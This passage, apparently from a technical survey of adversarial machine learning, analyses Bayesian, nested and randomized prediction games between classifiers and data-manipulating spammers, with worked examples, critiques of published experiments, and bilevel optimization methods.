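$$\hat\theta_{+1}(w,\dot x;c)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,(w^{\top}\dot x_i-z_i)^2+\sum_{i=1}^n\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2 .$$

As in the least-squares Stackelberg game, $y_i$ is the true label and $z_i$ is the prediction that the data generator wants. The data generator's type is the vector $c=(c_1,\dots,c_n)$, which measures how much it cares about each prediction relative to keeping the data unchanged, so $c_i=1/g$ in the earlier notation. A data generator with $c_i=0$ is honest and leaves the data alone. The data generator knows $c$, while the learner knows only the prior over $c$.

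The learner must pick one weight vector for all types, but each type can reply in its own way. A strategy for the data generator is therefore a function $\sigma$ that assigns an altered sample to every possible $c$. A Bayesian equilibrium is a pair $(w^*,\sigma^*)$ with

$$w^*\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb E\big[\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\sigma^*(c))\big],\qquad \sigma^*(c)\in\arg\min_{\dot x}\ \hat\theta_{+1}(w^*,\dot x;c)\ \text{ for (almost) every }c,$$

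where the expectation is over the prior. If the prior puts all its weight on one type, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Squared losses give each type a simple best response,

$$\dot x_i=x_i-\frac{c_i\,(w^{\top}x_i-z_i)}{1+c_i\|w\|^2}\,w ,$$

which is the reply from the least-squares game with $g$ replaced by $1/c_i$. Setting the gradient of the learner's expected cost to zero gives its side of the equilibrium:

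$$w=\Big(I+\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,\mathbb E[\dot x_i\dot x_i^{\top}]\Big)^{-1}\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,y_i\,\mathbb E[\dot x_i].$$

This is ridge regression on data averaged over the types. The matrix $\mathbb E[\dot x_i\dot x_i^{\top}]$ equals $\mathbb E[\dot x_i]\,\mathbb E[\dot x_i]^{\top}$ plus the covariance of $\dot x_i$, so variation across types in where a data point ends up acts as an additional penalty on the weights. A learner who replaces the prior with its average loses this penalty.

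Even when the learner has a prior over the data generator's type, the data generator in a simultaneous game must know that prior, because it has to work out $w^*$, which depends on it. If the learner moves first, the data generator can observe $w$ instead. The learner then minimizes $\mathbb E[\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\sigma_w(c))]$, where $\sigma_w(c)$ is the best response of type $c$ to $w$.

### Half honest, half manipulative

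The one-point game from the first section needs only a small change to show what a prior does. The numbers are again illustrative. Let $x=1$, $y=1$ and $z=0$, with no penalty on the learner's weight. Half of the data providers are honest and send $x'=1$. The other half manipulate with $g=4$ and send $x'=4/(4+w^2)$. The learner's expected loss is

$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12\Big(\frac{4w}{4+w^2}-1\Big)^2 .$$

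A learner that prepares only for manipulators picks $w=2$. Manipulators halve the feature, so the learner has no loss on them. But it predicts 2 for every honest provider, and its expected loss is 0.5. A learner that ignores manipulation picks $w=1$ and has an expected loss of only 0.02.

| What the learner prepares for | $w$ | Loss, honest | Loss, manipulator | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
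| Manipulators only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Honest providers only | 1 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |
| One average provider | 1.17 | 0.0294 | 0.0163 | 0.0229 |
| Whichever type is worse | 1.14 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 |
| Both types, simultaneous | 1.11 | 0.0130 | 0.0224 | 0.0177 |
| Both types, learner leads | 1.07 | 0.0052 | 0.0280 | 0.0166 |

The Bayesian leader raises its weight only slightly above 1, because raising it further would add more loss from overshooting on honest providers than it would remove on manipulators. The small increase reduces the expected loss from 0.02 to about 0.017.

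The average provider in the third row has $c=1/8$, halfway between 0 and 1/4. Preparing for this provider does worse than ignoring manipulation, even though the learner has the average right, because no actual provider has $c=1/8$.

The prior can also stabilize the simultaneous game. If all providers are manipulators and they reply to a weight $w$, the learner's reply to them is $1+w^2/4$. The only equilibrium is at $w=2$, and if the players take turns replying from any larger weight, the weight grows without limit. With honest providers in the population, the learner's reply always lies between 1 and about 1.21, and alternating replies converge to 1.11 from any starting point.

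### When the equilibrium is unique, and how to find it

Großhans and colleagues derived conditions under which the regression game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. Their theorem covers squared losses. Guo and colleagues generalize it to other convex, smooth costs, such as the logistic loss. Let $G_c(w,\dot x)$ stack the gradient of the learner's cost with respect to $w$ and the gradient of the data generator's cost with respect to $\dot x$, when the type is $c$. The condition is that

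$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(G_c(w,\sigma(c))-G_c(w',\sigma'(c))\big)^{\top}\big((w,\sigma(c))-(w',\sigma'(c))\big)\Big]>0$$

for any two different pairs of strategies. This is the strict monotonicity that guaranteed a unique equilibrium in Nash logistic regression, averaged over the types. The earlier argument against a second equilibrium still works with an expectation in front of each term. If the action sets are also closed, bounded and convex, an equilibrium exists.

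For squared losses the bounds on the action sets do real work. Take one data point with $x=y=1$, $z=0$ and a known type $c=1$, and let the learner's cost be $(wx'-1)^2+w^2$. At $w=x'=2$ the pseudo-Jacobian is

$$\begin{bmatrix}10&14\\16&10\end{bmatrix},$$

and the vector $(1,-1)$ gives it a quadratic form of $-10$. The slope of a squared loss grows with the error, so no fixed penalty can outweigh it everywhere. Guo and colleagues' own quadratic example allows weights and data of any size, so their uniqueness theorem does not apply to it.

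The right-hand side of the equation for $w$ above depends on $w$ through the altered data, so one can try to solve the equation by inserting the current weights, computing the averages and repeating. The 2013 algorithm is a fixed-point method. Guo and colleagues' implementation runs it for 20 iterations and approximates the data generator's reply with a first-order Taylor expansion. They note that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

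They propose two methods that do, if the condition above holds in a suitable form. One works with any prior, but has to approximate expectations over it at every step. The other needs a finite number of types. At each step it draws one type at random from the prior, then takes a gradient step for the learner and for that type only, so the time per step doesn't grow with the number of types. After $t$ steps, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium is of order $1/t$. They did not test either method.

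Guo and colleagues tested a third approach, which substitutes the data generator's best response into the learner's cost and minimizes the expected cost over $w$ by stochastic gradient descent. This solves the leader's problem, because the data generator's response changes with $w$ during the minimization, although they say it computes the Bayesian equilibrium. In the two-type example, the method would return 1.07 instead of 1.11.

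Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum of the leader's problem. If there are finitely many types and each type has a single factor $c$ for all examples, the learner could avoid this by solving a least-squares problem on a sphere for each length of $w$, as in the least-squares game with a penalty.

### Tests of the regression game

Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian equilibrium in experiments with the Nash equilibrium, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on Spambase, without minimax. They drew 500 emails for training and 500 for testing, and repeated this ten times. The data generator's weights came from a Gaussian, gamma or lognormal prior. They computed an equilibrium on each half of the data, then took the learner's model from the training half and the altered emails from the test half. They also drew 500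 sets of actual weights from the prior.

The stochastic-gradient method had a lower root mean squared error than the fixed-point algorithm, the Nash strategy and ridge regression. The Nash strategy and ridge regression did fairly well when the prior's variance was small but badly when it was large. This is unsurprising given the two-type example, because the Nash strategy in this test prepares for a single data generator with the average weights.

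Other features of the test make the results harder to interpret. If the stochastic-gradient method found the leader's weights, part of its advantage over the fixed-point algorithm may come from solving a different game. The Gaussian prior had a mean and standard deviation of 1 unless the researchers varied them, and about 16% of draws from such a distribution are negative. Unless the researchers discarded those draws, some simulated data generators would have wanted predictions as far as possible from their own targets. The researchers also always drew the simulated adversary from the prior that the Bayesian learner assumed, so the test measures the value of a correct prior, which a real provider would not have.

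### One game inside another

In 2016, two of the researchers behind the adversarial support vector machine proposed a different approach, a nested Stackelberg game. They first solve a separate inner game against each adversary type, with the learner as leader, and each inner game produces a classifier. A type could be one attack strength, such as a particular value of $C_f$ or $C_\delta$ from the previous section.

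The outer game is a Bayesian Stackelberg game in which the learner chooses among the finished classifiers. It commits to using classifier $j$ with probability $m_j$, and each type then picks the attack that suits it best against this mixture. If type $k$ has prior probability $p_k$, the learner solves

$$\min_{m}\ \sum_k p_k\sum_j m_j\,L_j(a_k)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad a_k\in\arg\min_a\ \sum_j m_j\,C_{k,j}(a)\ \text{ for all }k,$$

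where $L_j(a)$ is the loss of classifier $j$ under attack $a$, and $C_{k,j}(a)$ is the cost to type $k$ of making that attack against that classifier. With finitely many classifiers and attacks, the losses and costs fit into tables that the learner can fill in advance. The expensive training happens once per type, and a change in the prior requires solving only the outer game again. On synthetic and real data, the researchers report that the nested game defends more reliably against several types of attacker.

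This convenience leaves the learner with fewer models to choose from. In the two-type example, the inner games produce $w=1$ for honest providers and $w=2$ for manipulators. Suppose the learner uses $w=2$ with probability $m$, and the manipulators know $m$ but not which weight the learner will draw. Honest providers then contribute $m/2$ to the expected loss, and the loss on manipulators also rises as $m$ increases from zero. The best mixture is $m=0$, with a loss of 0.02. The learner cannot choose the compromise at $w=1.07$ because it is not the best reply to either type, so no inner game produces it.

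This example disfavours mixing because squared loss penalises one large error more than several small ones. Mixing helps more when an attack that fools one classifier fails against another.

### Simulating the attacker's decision

Solving either kind of Bayesian game still means finding an equilibrium or an exact best response. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead treats the attacker's decision as an uncertain event and estimates its probability. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied this method to the spam problem that Dalvi and colleagues had studied in 2004. They object mainly to the earlier model's assumption of common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's utilities and probabilities.

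Suppose a message $x'$ arrives, and let $\mathcal X'$ be the set of original messages that an attacker could have turned into it. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter should call the message spam when

$$P(\text{spam})\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}P(x\to x'\mid x)\,P(x\mid\text{spam})\ >\ P(\text{legitimate})\,P(x'\mid\text{legitimate}).$$

An ordinary classifier trained on clean data can supply everything except $P(x\to x'\mid x)$, the probability that a spammer who starts with $x$ sends $x'$. With common knowledge, this probability is 1 for some originals and 0 for the rest, because the defender can calculate the spammer's best move. Without it, the defender has to estimate the probability by simulation:

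1. Draw a random attacker, with its own gain from getting through, loss from being caught, cost per change, appetite for risk and beliefs about how likely the filter is to catch each version of the message.
2. Find the change to $x$ that maximizes this attacker's expected utility.
3. Repeat this for many random attackers, and count the share who turn $x$ into $x'$.

The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to specify. They concern the filter, which depends on what the defender expects the attacker to do, and that in turn depends on the attacker's beliefs. The defender could model this hierarchy level by level and stop where it has no more information. As a shortcut, Naveiro and colleagues centre the attacker's estimate of the chance of being caught on the filter's estimated probability that the message is spam, and add random variation.

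The method was tested on Spambase, with 54 yes-or-no features for words and an attacker who could add at most one word. The attacker gained 5 if its message got through, lost 5 if it was caught, and lost 0.5 for adding a word. Its utility was $e^{0.5v}$, where $v$ is its net gain, so it was risk-seeking. With these numbers, a spammer whose message has a 10% chance of getting through will add a word if that raises the chance above about 13%, so nearly every spammer adds one.

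Over 100 random splits of the data, tampering greatly reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes, while the new method's accuracy stayed above 0.9. The new method was more accurate on tampered mail than naive Bayes was on clean mail, mostly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. Naveiro and colleagues explain that spammers in this model rarely send a message unaltered, so a message that looks like unaltered spam probably isn't spam. This advantage depends on spammers altering their messages, and the filter would miss more spam from senders who stopped doing so.

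The simulated attackers in this test had exactly the average characteristics that the defender expected. Naveiro and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the attackers' beliefs about the filter differed from those the defender had assumed. They compared their method with a game-theoretic filter that treats the assumed beliefs as certain. When the attackers' beliefs were close to the assumed ones, their method did about as well as the game-theoretic filter, or worse if the defender assumed too much uncertainty. When the beliefs were further off, their method was more accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 0.89 in every setting where the errors in the assumed beliefs followed the distribution it modelled, and above 0.87 where they followed a different one.

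The simulation has to run for each incoming message, whereas a prediction game is solved during training. If an attacker could change any of the 54 words, a message would have $2^{54}$ possible originals. If the attacker can add at most two words, a message with 20 of the listed words has 211 possible originals, and simulating a thousand attackers for each means solving 211,000 decision problems to classify one email. Naveiro and colleagues reduce this computation by sampling the originals and by stopping as soon as the evidence for spam is strong enough.

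### Wrong priors and hidden types

A Bayesian learner can be wrong about how common each type is. The next table shows the leader's expected loss in the two-type example when the actual share of manipulators differs from the share it assumed.

| Assumed share of manipulators | $w$ | Actual share 10% | Actual share 50% | Actual share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
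| 50% | 1.07 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 90% | 1.27 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.015 |

Suspecting too many providers raises the loss more here than suspecting too few. A learner who assumes 90% when the truth is 10% has about 16 times the lowest possible loss, while the opposite mistake roughly doubles it. A learner who doesn't know the shares could choose $w=1.14$, where both types cause a loss of 0.0195, so the loss doesn't depend on the shares.

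The prior can also leave out the real type. Suppose half the providers manipulate, as the learner believes, but with $g=1$ instead of 4. The leader's weight of 1.07 then has an expected loss of 0.128, only slightly above the 0.125 of the best possible weight. Most of the added loss comes from the manipulators' greater freedom, and better information would not have prevented it. Other cost functions could give different results, so it makes sense for a learner to repeat this kind of calculation with its own model before spending money on a better prior.

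Learning a better prior from data is difficult even when the learner sees both the original and altered features. With squared losses, the learner can infer from the shift only the ratio of the remaining distance to the target, $z_i-w^{\top}\dot x_i$, to the penalty on changes, $g$. At $w=1$, a provider with $g=4$ and target $z=0$ changes the feature from 1 to 0.8, and so does a provider with $g=1$ and $z=0.6$. To tell them apart, the learner has to deploy a different weight. At $w=2$, the first sends 0.5 and the second 0.44. Collecting more data without changing the model may not separate them. In practice, learners usually see only the altered features, so at $w=1$ they also can't distinguish either provider from an honest one whose feature is 0.8. Faster solvers, such as the 2026 algorithm of Wei and colleagues, don't resolve this ambiguity.

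A learner that receives feedback may be able to adjust its classifier directly, without estimating types. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study a Bayesian game in which a defender tries to detect attacks. The number of possible classifiers is exponential in the number of possible data points, which is exponential in the number of features, but Roussillon and Loiseau prove that threshold rules with few parameters are enough to describe every equilibrium. In an online version, the defender updates these parameters after each classification. Its regret, the extra loss from not having known the best classifier from the start, does not depend on the number of possible data points. Their simulations include a credit-card fraud game built from real transaction data.

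That kind of learning requires feedback on whether each decision was right. A bank eventually hears about most fraudulent payments from its customers, but an email service may never learn that it blocked a legitimate message. A patient manipulator also has a reason to behave like an honest provider while the learner is still forming its beliefs. The games in this section cannot represent this behavior because each type plays only once.

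## Randomized classifiers and randomized attacks

A learner can make its adversary uncertain by drawing its classifier at random from several. The adversary may know the probabilities, but it has to change its data before it knows which one was drawn.

Suppose a provider has two spam filters that look at different words, and a spammer can change enough words to get past one filter but not both. If the provider always uses the first filter, all the spam gets through. If it chooses a filter by coin toss for each message, only half does. The provider could also block every message that either filter flags, which would stop this spammer. But if each filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, and never the same messages, the combined rule blocks 2% of it, while the coin toss still blocks 1%. Randomizing is therefore most useful when using every defence at once would cause too many false alarms.

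An adversary that faces several classifiers has a similar reason to randomize. A learner that can predict the attack can switch to a classifier that resists it. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, treat this as a zero-sum game and compute the adversary's mixed strategy with multiplicative weights. Each round shifts probability towards the classifiers that did best against the last attack, then computes the adversary's best response to the new mixture.

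### Choosing distributions instead of weights

Samuel Rota Bulò, Battista Biggio and colleagues brought randomness into the Potsdam Nash game in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*. The learner picks the parameters $q_{-1}$ of a probability distribution over weight vectors, and the data generator picks the parameters $q_{+1}$ of a distribution over altered samples. Each player minimizes its expected cost,

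$$\bar\theta_{v}(q_{-1},q_{+1})=\mathbb E\big[\hat\theta_{v}(w,\dot x)\big],\qquad w\sim p_{-1}(\cdot\,;q_{-1}),\quad \dot x\sim p_{+1}(\cdot\,;q_{+1}),$$

where $v$ is $-1$ for the learner and $+1$ for the data generator. In their main example, an SVM, both distributions are Gaussian with independent coordinates. The learner chooses a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, and the data generator chooses them for every feature of every message. The learner has the hinge loss, and the data generator has $[1+y_is_i]_+$, where $s_i$ is the score, plus the squared transformation cost. As written, the second loss gives honest senders a reason to get their own mail blocked, which the label-free loss of Nash logistic regression avoided.

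An equilibrium exists if the parameter sets are closed, bounded and convex, both expected costs are continuous, and each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in that player's own parameters. Quasi-convexity is weaker than convexity and requires only that the parameters with a cost below any given level form a convex set. The SVM game meets these conditions. Each Gaussian weight equals its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal variable, so it is linear in the mean and standard deviation, and the expected cost is convex in them.

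For uniqueness, Rota Bulò and colleagues use Rosen's condition again, now for the expected costs. Their main test is

$$(\rho_{-1}\lambda^{\Omega}_{-1}+\lambda^{L}_{-1})(\rho_{+1}\lambda^{\Omega}_{+1}+\lambda^{L}_{+1})>\tau .$$

Here $\lambda^{\Omega}$ and $\lambda^{L}$ are the smallest curvatures of a player's expected penalty and expected loss in its own parameters, and $\tau$ measures how strongly each player's choice affects the other's gradient. Unlike the condition for the deterministic game, this condition does not require the two losses to have equal curvature. Averaging over a Gaussian also smooths the corner of the hinge loss, so the game can use an ordinary SVM, whereas Brückner and colleagues had to design a smooth substitute. The supplement gives a second set of conditions, which are the deterministic conditions in averaged form, including equal curvature.

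The SVM game still isn't guaranteed to have a unique equilibrium, because the SVM doesn't penalize the constant $b$ that it adds to every score. Penalizing $b$ or setting it to zero would guarantee uniqueness if the other penalties were large enough. Rota Bulò and colleagues preferred to keep the standard SVM, arguing that penalties large enough to ensure uniqueness could weaken both players and produce a worse filter.

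They compute the equilibrium with the extragradient method from the deterministic game, applied to means and standard deviations. The expected hinge loss has no simple formula, so they treat $1-y_is_i$ as Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a reasonable approximation when there are many features. The expected loss is then

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

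where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density.

They also mistakenly claim that the existence conditions make the pseudo-gradient monotone, which would guarantee convergence. The deterministic game is a special case in which every distribution puts all its probability on one point, so the earlier one-message game with three equilibria meets the existence conditions. But that game can't be monotone, because the equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set, and a set of exactly three points isn't convex.

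### Why neither player wants to randomize

In this game, each player does best with the smallest standard deviations allowed, whatever the opponent does, because randomness increases the player's own expected loss. For example, a message exactly on the margin has $\mu=0$ and no hinge loss if $\sigma=0$, but an expected loss of about 0.20 if $\sigma=0.5$. The squared penalties also grow with the standard deviations. The conclusion doesn't depend on the Gaussian approximation, since it follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average.

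At equilibrium, all the randomness comes from the lower limits that the researchers set on the variances. In their experiments, the variance of each weight had to be at least $10^{-6}$. For an email with 100 of the listed words, this gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with a margin of 1, so randomizing the weights hides almost nothing from an attacker. The variance of each altered feature had to be at least $10^{-3}$. This noise has more effect because it raises the learner's expected loss more when the weights are large. It therefore acts as an extra penalty on large weights, like the variation across types in the Bayesian regression game.

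The coin toss between two filters helped because a blocked message counts as a full success and a missed one as a full failure. This all-or-nothing loss is not convex, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply.

### Tests on digits, spam and PDF malware

Rota Bulò and colleagues compared their randomized SVM with a standard SVM, the Nash SVM and the SVM for invariances. They trained each on 1,000 samples, tuned it on another 1,000 and averaged the results over five repetitions. They scored each classifier by the share of malicious test items it detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ones.

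| Task | Features | What the attacker could change | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 784 pixels | Any pixel | Randomized SVM about equal to Nash SVM |
| Digits 6 and 7 | 784 pixels | Any pixel | Randomized SVM about equal to SVM for invariances, which beat Nash SVM |
| Spam (TREC 2007) | 1,000 words | Add or remove words | Only the randomized SVM and the SVM for invariances beat the standard SVM |
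| PDF malware | 114 keywords | Add keywords only | Randomized SVM and SVM for invariances well ahead of the other two |

The PDF data contained 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files. The attacker could not remove keywords, because deleting objects from a malicious PDF may break the attack it carries.

The attacker moved each malicious item as far as possible towards the legitimate side, up to a distance $d_{\max}$. For words and keywords, this meant switching up to $d_{\max}$ of the features with the largest weights. For digits, whose pixels range from 0 to 1, the paper illustrates attacks at distances of 2.5 and 5. A distance of 5 can turn 25 pixels from black to white. The paper reports detection rates only as curves. Without an attack, all four classifiers detected almost every malicious digit and performed similarly on spam. On PDFs, the two most robust classifiers had slightly lower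 detection rates than the others.

The randomized SVM was the only one of the four classifiers to be among the most robust in every task. But these tests can't show the value of hiding the draw, because the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the result on spam to more even weights, which force an attacker to change more words. To guarantee an equilibrium, they limited each mean weight to between $-W$ and $W$, and chose the value of $W$ from 0.01 to 1 that worked best under simulated attacks. A tight limit evens out the weights without any randomness, and the paper mentions no such limit for the other classifiers. Testing a standard SVM with the same limit would have shown whether the game improved robustness beyond the effect of the limit.

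### Random thresholds

In some games with yes-or-no verdicts, the defender does gain by mixing. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any rule that either flags or passes each possible pattern of behaviour $v$. With probability $p$, the defender faces an attacker, who gains a reward $R(v)$ and loses $c_d$ if flagged. Otherwise it faces an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a known distribution $P_N$. Per attacker, the defender's payoff is

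$$-R(v)+c_d\,\mathbf 1[v\text{ is flagged}]-\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\,P_N(\text{flagged patterns}),$$

where $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm. The attacker's choice doesn't affect the last term, so the players have the same best responses as in a zero-sum game, and linear programming can find an equilibrium.

With $m$ possible patterns there are $2^m$ rules, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only the $m+1$ threshold rules, which flag every pattern whose reward is at least some threshold. The payoffs depend only on how likely the defender is to flag each pattern. If ordinary users sometimes show every pattern, then at equilibrium this probability never falls as the reward rises. If the defender flagged a less rewarding pattern more often than a more rewarding one, the attacker would abandon the less rewarding pattern, and the defender would have no reason to keep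 flagging it. The defender can produce any nondecreasing set of probabilities by randomizing over thresholds.

Let the distinct rewards be $r_1<r_2<\dots$. Apart from the ends of the range in use, the defender picks the threshold $r_i$ with probability $\beta_i$ and the attacker picks the reward $r_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, where

$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i).$$

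The defender randomizes over thresholds so that the attacker is indifferent between rewards. The attacker imitates ordinary users, choosing each pattern with probability proportional to how often they show it, which makes the defender indifferent between thresholds.

Suppose an attacker can be active at level 1, 2 or 3, with a reward equal to the level, and that ordinary users choose these levels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let $p=0.2$, $c_d=4$ and $c_{fa}=2$. At equilibrium the defender flags levels 2 and 3 with probability 1/4, only level 3 with probability 1/4, and nobody with probability 1/2. The attacker then expects a payoff of 1 at every level, and the defender loses 2 per attacker, including false alarms. The best fixed rule flags only level 3, but the attacker then chooses level 2 and the defender loses 2.8 per attacker.

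The model assumes attackers keep their reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues note that this assumption fits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but not spam that a filter blocks. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý and colleagues (2014) also found that choosing a detector's threshold at random forces attackers to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected loss.

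### What repeated queries reveal

An attacker who sends enough test messages can estimate how often the defender flags each pattern. In the threshold game this doesn't harm the defender, because its equilibrium mixture guarantees the lowest loss it can against any reply. Its loss would stay at 2 even if it published the probabilities.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, are less optimistic about randomizing. They prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy it from its verdicts. Randomizing makes the copy imperfect. If the defender uses classifier 1 with probability $p$ and classifier 2 otherwise, and the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs, the attacker's best single copy is wrong on a share

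$$\Delta\min(p,1-p).$$

Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, so the attacker's copy is wrong on at most 5%. In tests on the Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features and chose between them at random. This made copying harder, but the benefit shrank as the defender's training sample grew, probably because the two classifiers became more alike.

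Against a targeted attack, which is crafted to fool one classifier, they find that the defender should always choose between its two classifiers with equal probability. The attack succeeds if the defender draws the targeted classifier, and otherwise succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$. The overall success rate is $1-\Delta/2$, which is at least 95% in the example, so randomizing barely helps there.

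However, this calculation assumes that the classifiers disagree on crafted inputs as often as on ordinary ones. Even if the two filters at the start of this section agreed on nearly all ordinary mail, a message rewritten to fool one would still fail against the other. The benefit of randomizing depends on how often an attack on one classifier also works on the other, and $\Delta$ may be a poor measure of that. A more capable attacker could also look for inputs that fool both classifiers, and Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that randomizing gives no protection against those.

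For indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad range of inputs, they usually recommend using the more accurate classifier alone. In their simplest model, a successful attack causes an error whichever classifier the defender draws, so mixing in the less accurate one mostly adds ordinary mistakes. Mixing can help only by leading the attacker to target the classifier that is harder to attack.

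This recommendation depends on the two classifiers being about equally vulnerable. Suppose the error rates are 6% and 4%, and an attack aimed at the weaker classifier affects 30% of inputs. If the attacker targets the classifier that best fits the verdicts, equal mixing is better once an attack on the more accurate classifier affects more than about 30.7% of inputs. If the attacker instead targets whichever classifier causes the defender the most errors, mixing is never better in this model.

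A follow-up, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2015), separates the two tasks. The learner first infers what attackers prefer, and then a large linear program chooses the randomized decisions within the defender's operational limits.

### When the attacker sees the draw

Drawing a new classifier for each message also makes verdicts inconsistent. If two equally likely classifiers disagree on 10% of legitimate messages, a legitimate sender who submits the same message twice gets different verdicts 5% of the time. In the threshold example, ordinary users at level 3 are flagged half the time for identical behaviour, which a bank or an employer might find hard to justify. Spammers can exploit the inconsistency by resending. A message that gets past only one of the two filters has about a 97% chance of getting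 through at least once in five attempts.

Keeping the same draw for a day, or for each account, makes the verdicts consistent. But it also lets an attacker test a few messages, work out which classifier is in use and then attack it. In the threshold example, this makes randomizing worse than the best fixed rule:

| Defender's rule | What the attacker knows | Defender's loss per attacker |
|---|---|---|
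| Always flag level 3 only | The rule | 2.80 |
| Random threshold | The probabilities | 2.00 |
| Random threshold | The threshold drawn | 3.25 |

If the attacker discovers the draw in a share $s$ of cases, the loss is $2+1.25s$. The random threshold therefore beats the fixed rule only if the attacker discovers the draw less than 64% of the time. A defender can estimate $s$ from how long it keeps each draw and how many test messages an attacker can send in that time.

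## Bilevel methods when the adversary's best response is not simple

The Stackelberg solvers described so far assume that the data generator has a simple best response. Brückner and Scheffer's single-level reduction requires a convex loss, a squared transformation cost and unrestricted data, and the global solvers for SPG-LS also require squared losses. Real adversaries may not meet these conditions. Limits on how a message can change make the best response non-differentiable at some points. A non-convex cost can have several local minima, not all of which are best responses. The adversary may also have several best responses that harm the learner to different degrees.

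Without limits on the data, the model's adversary may do things no real one would. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give an example with BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector. They compare new versions of a spam message about a compromised account with the original, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A sensible rewording has a similarity of 0.992 and gives the sender a loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters has a similarity of only 0.735 but gives a lower loss, 0.443. An unrestricted sender would therefore choose the nonsense, although it could not deceive any reader.

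### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

Write $F(w,x')$ for the learner's cost, $f(w,x')$ for the data generator's cost, and $S(w)$ for the set of the data generator's best responses to $w$. The optimistic and pessimistic problems are

$$\min_w\ \min_{x'\in S(w)}F(w,x')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_w\ \max_{x'\in S(w)}F(w,x') .$$

A small example with illustrative numbers shows that their solutions can differ. A learner with squared loss predicts $wx$ and has two data points, both with label 1. The first is fixed at $x=1$. The data generator chooses the second, $x'$, anywhere between $-1$ and $1$ without a penalty. It wants only a prediction of at most 0, so its cost is $\max(0,wx')$. If $w$ is positive, every $x'$ from $-1$ to 0 is a best response. The learner's cost is $(w-1)^2+(wx'-1)^2$.

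An optimistic learner expects $x'=0$ and picks $w=1$. A pessimistic learner expects $x'=-1$, which makes its cost $2w^2+2$, so it picks $w=0$.

| Weight | Cost if ties favour the learner | Cost if ties go against it |
|---|---|---|
| $w=1$ (optimistic) | 1 | 4 |
| $w=0$ (pessimistic) | 2 | 2 |

The pessimistic formulation suits an adversary better, but it is harder to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes it as effectively a three-level task, since the solver must also find the most harmful of the best responses. A pessimistic solution may not exist. The review's existence theorem requires smooth functions, a closed and bounded feasible region, and a set $S(w)$ that is lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity means that for every best response to $w$, all weights near $w$ have a best response close to it.

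A pessimistic learner may have no best choice when the adversary has more than one best response. Suppose a filter blocks every message with a score above $b$, where $b$ lies between 0 and 2. A spam message has a score of 2, and its sender loses 1 if the filter blocks it or $(2-b)^2$ if the sender lowers the score to $b$. The sender rewrites the message if $b>1$, leaves it alone if $b<1$, and is indifferent at $b=1$. The learner loses 1 if the spam gets through, plus $0.2(2-b)$ from blocking legitimate mail. The optimistic solution is $b=1$, with a loss of 0.2, because it assumes that an indifferent sender leaves the message alone. A pessimistic learner assumes the sender rewrites it, so its loss is 1.2 at $b=1$ but only slightly more than 0.2 just below 1. It can always improve by moving closer to 1, so there is no best threshold. In practice it could settle for $b=0.99$, where it loses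 0.202.

### First-order conditions

The most common approach replaces the data generator's problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a problem with constraints. Take the one-point game from the first section with the learner's penalty $0.25w^2$, and suppose the data generator can't lower the feature below 0.8. The conditions are

$$2w^2x'+2(x'-1)-\beta=0,\qquad \beta\ge0,\quad x'\ge0.8,\quad \beta\,(x'-0.8)=0 .$$

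The learner minimizes its cost over $w$, $x'$ and the multiplier $\beta$, subject to these conditions. The last condition requires $\beta=0$ or $x'=0.8$. With $\beta=0$, the data generator plays its unconstrained response $1/(1+w^2)$, which is allowed only when $|w| \le 0.5$. For larger weights, it plays $x'=0.8$. With this limit, the learner's best weight is about 0.90 and its cost is 0.28, compared with 0.40 without the limit.

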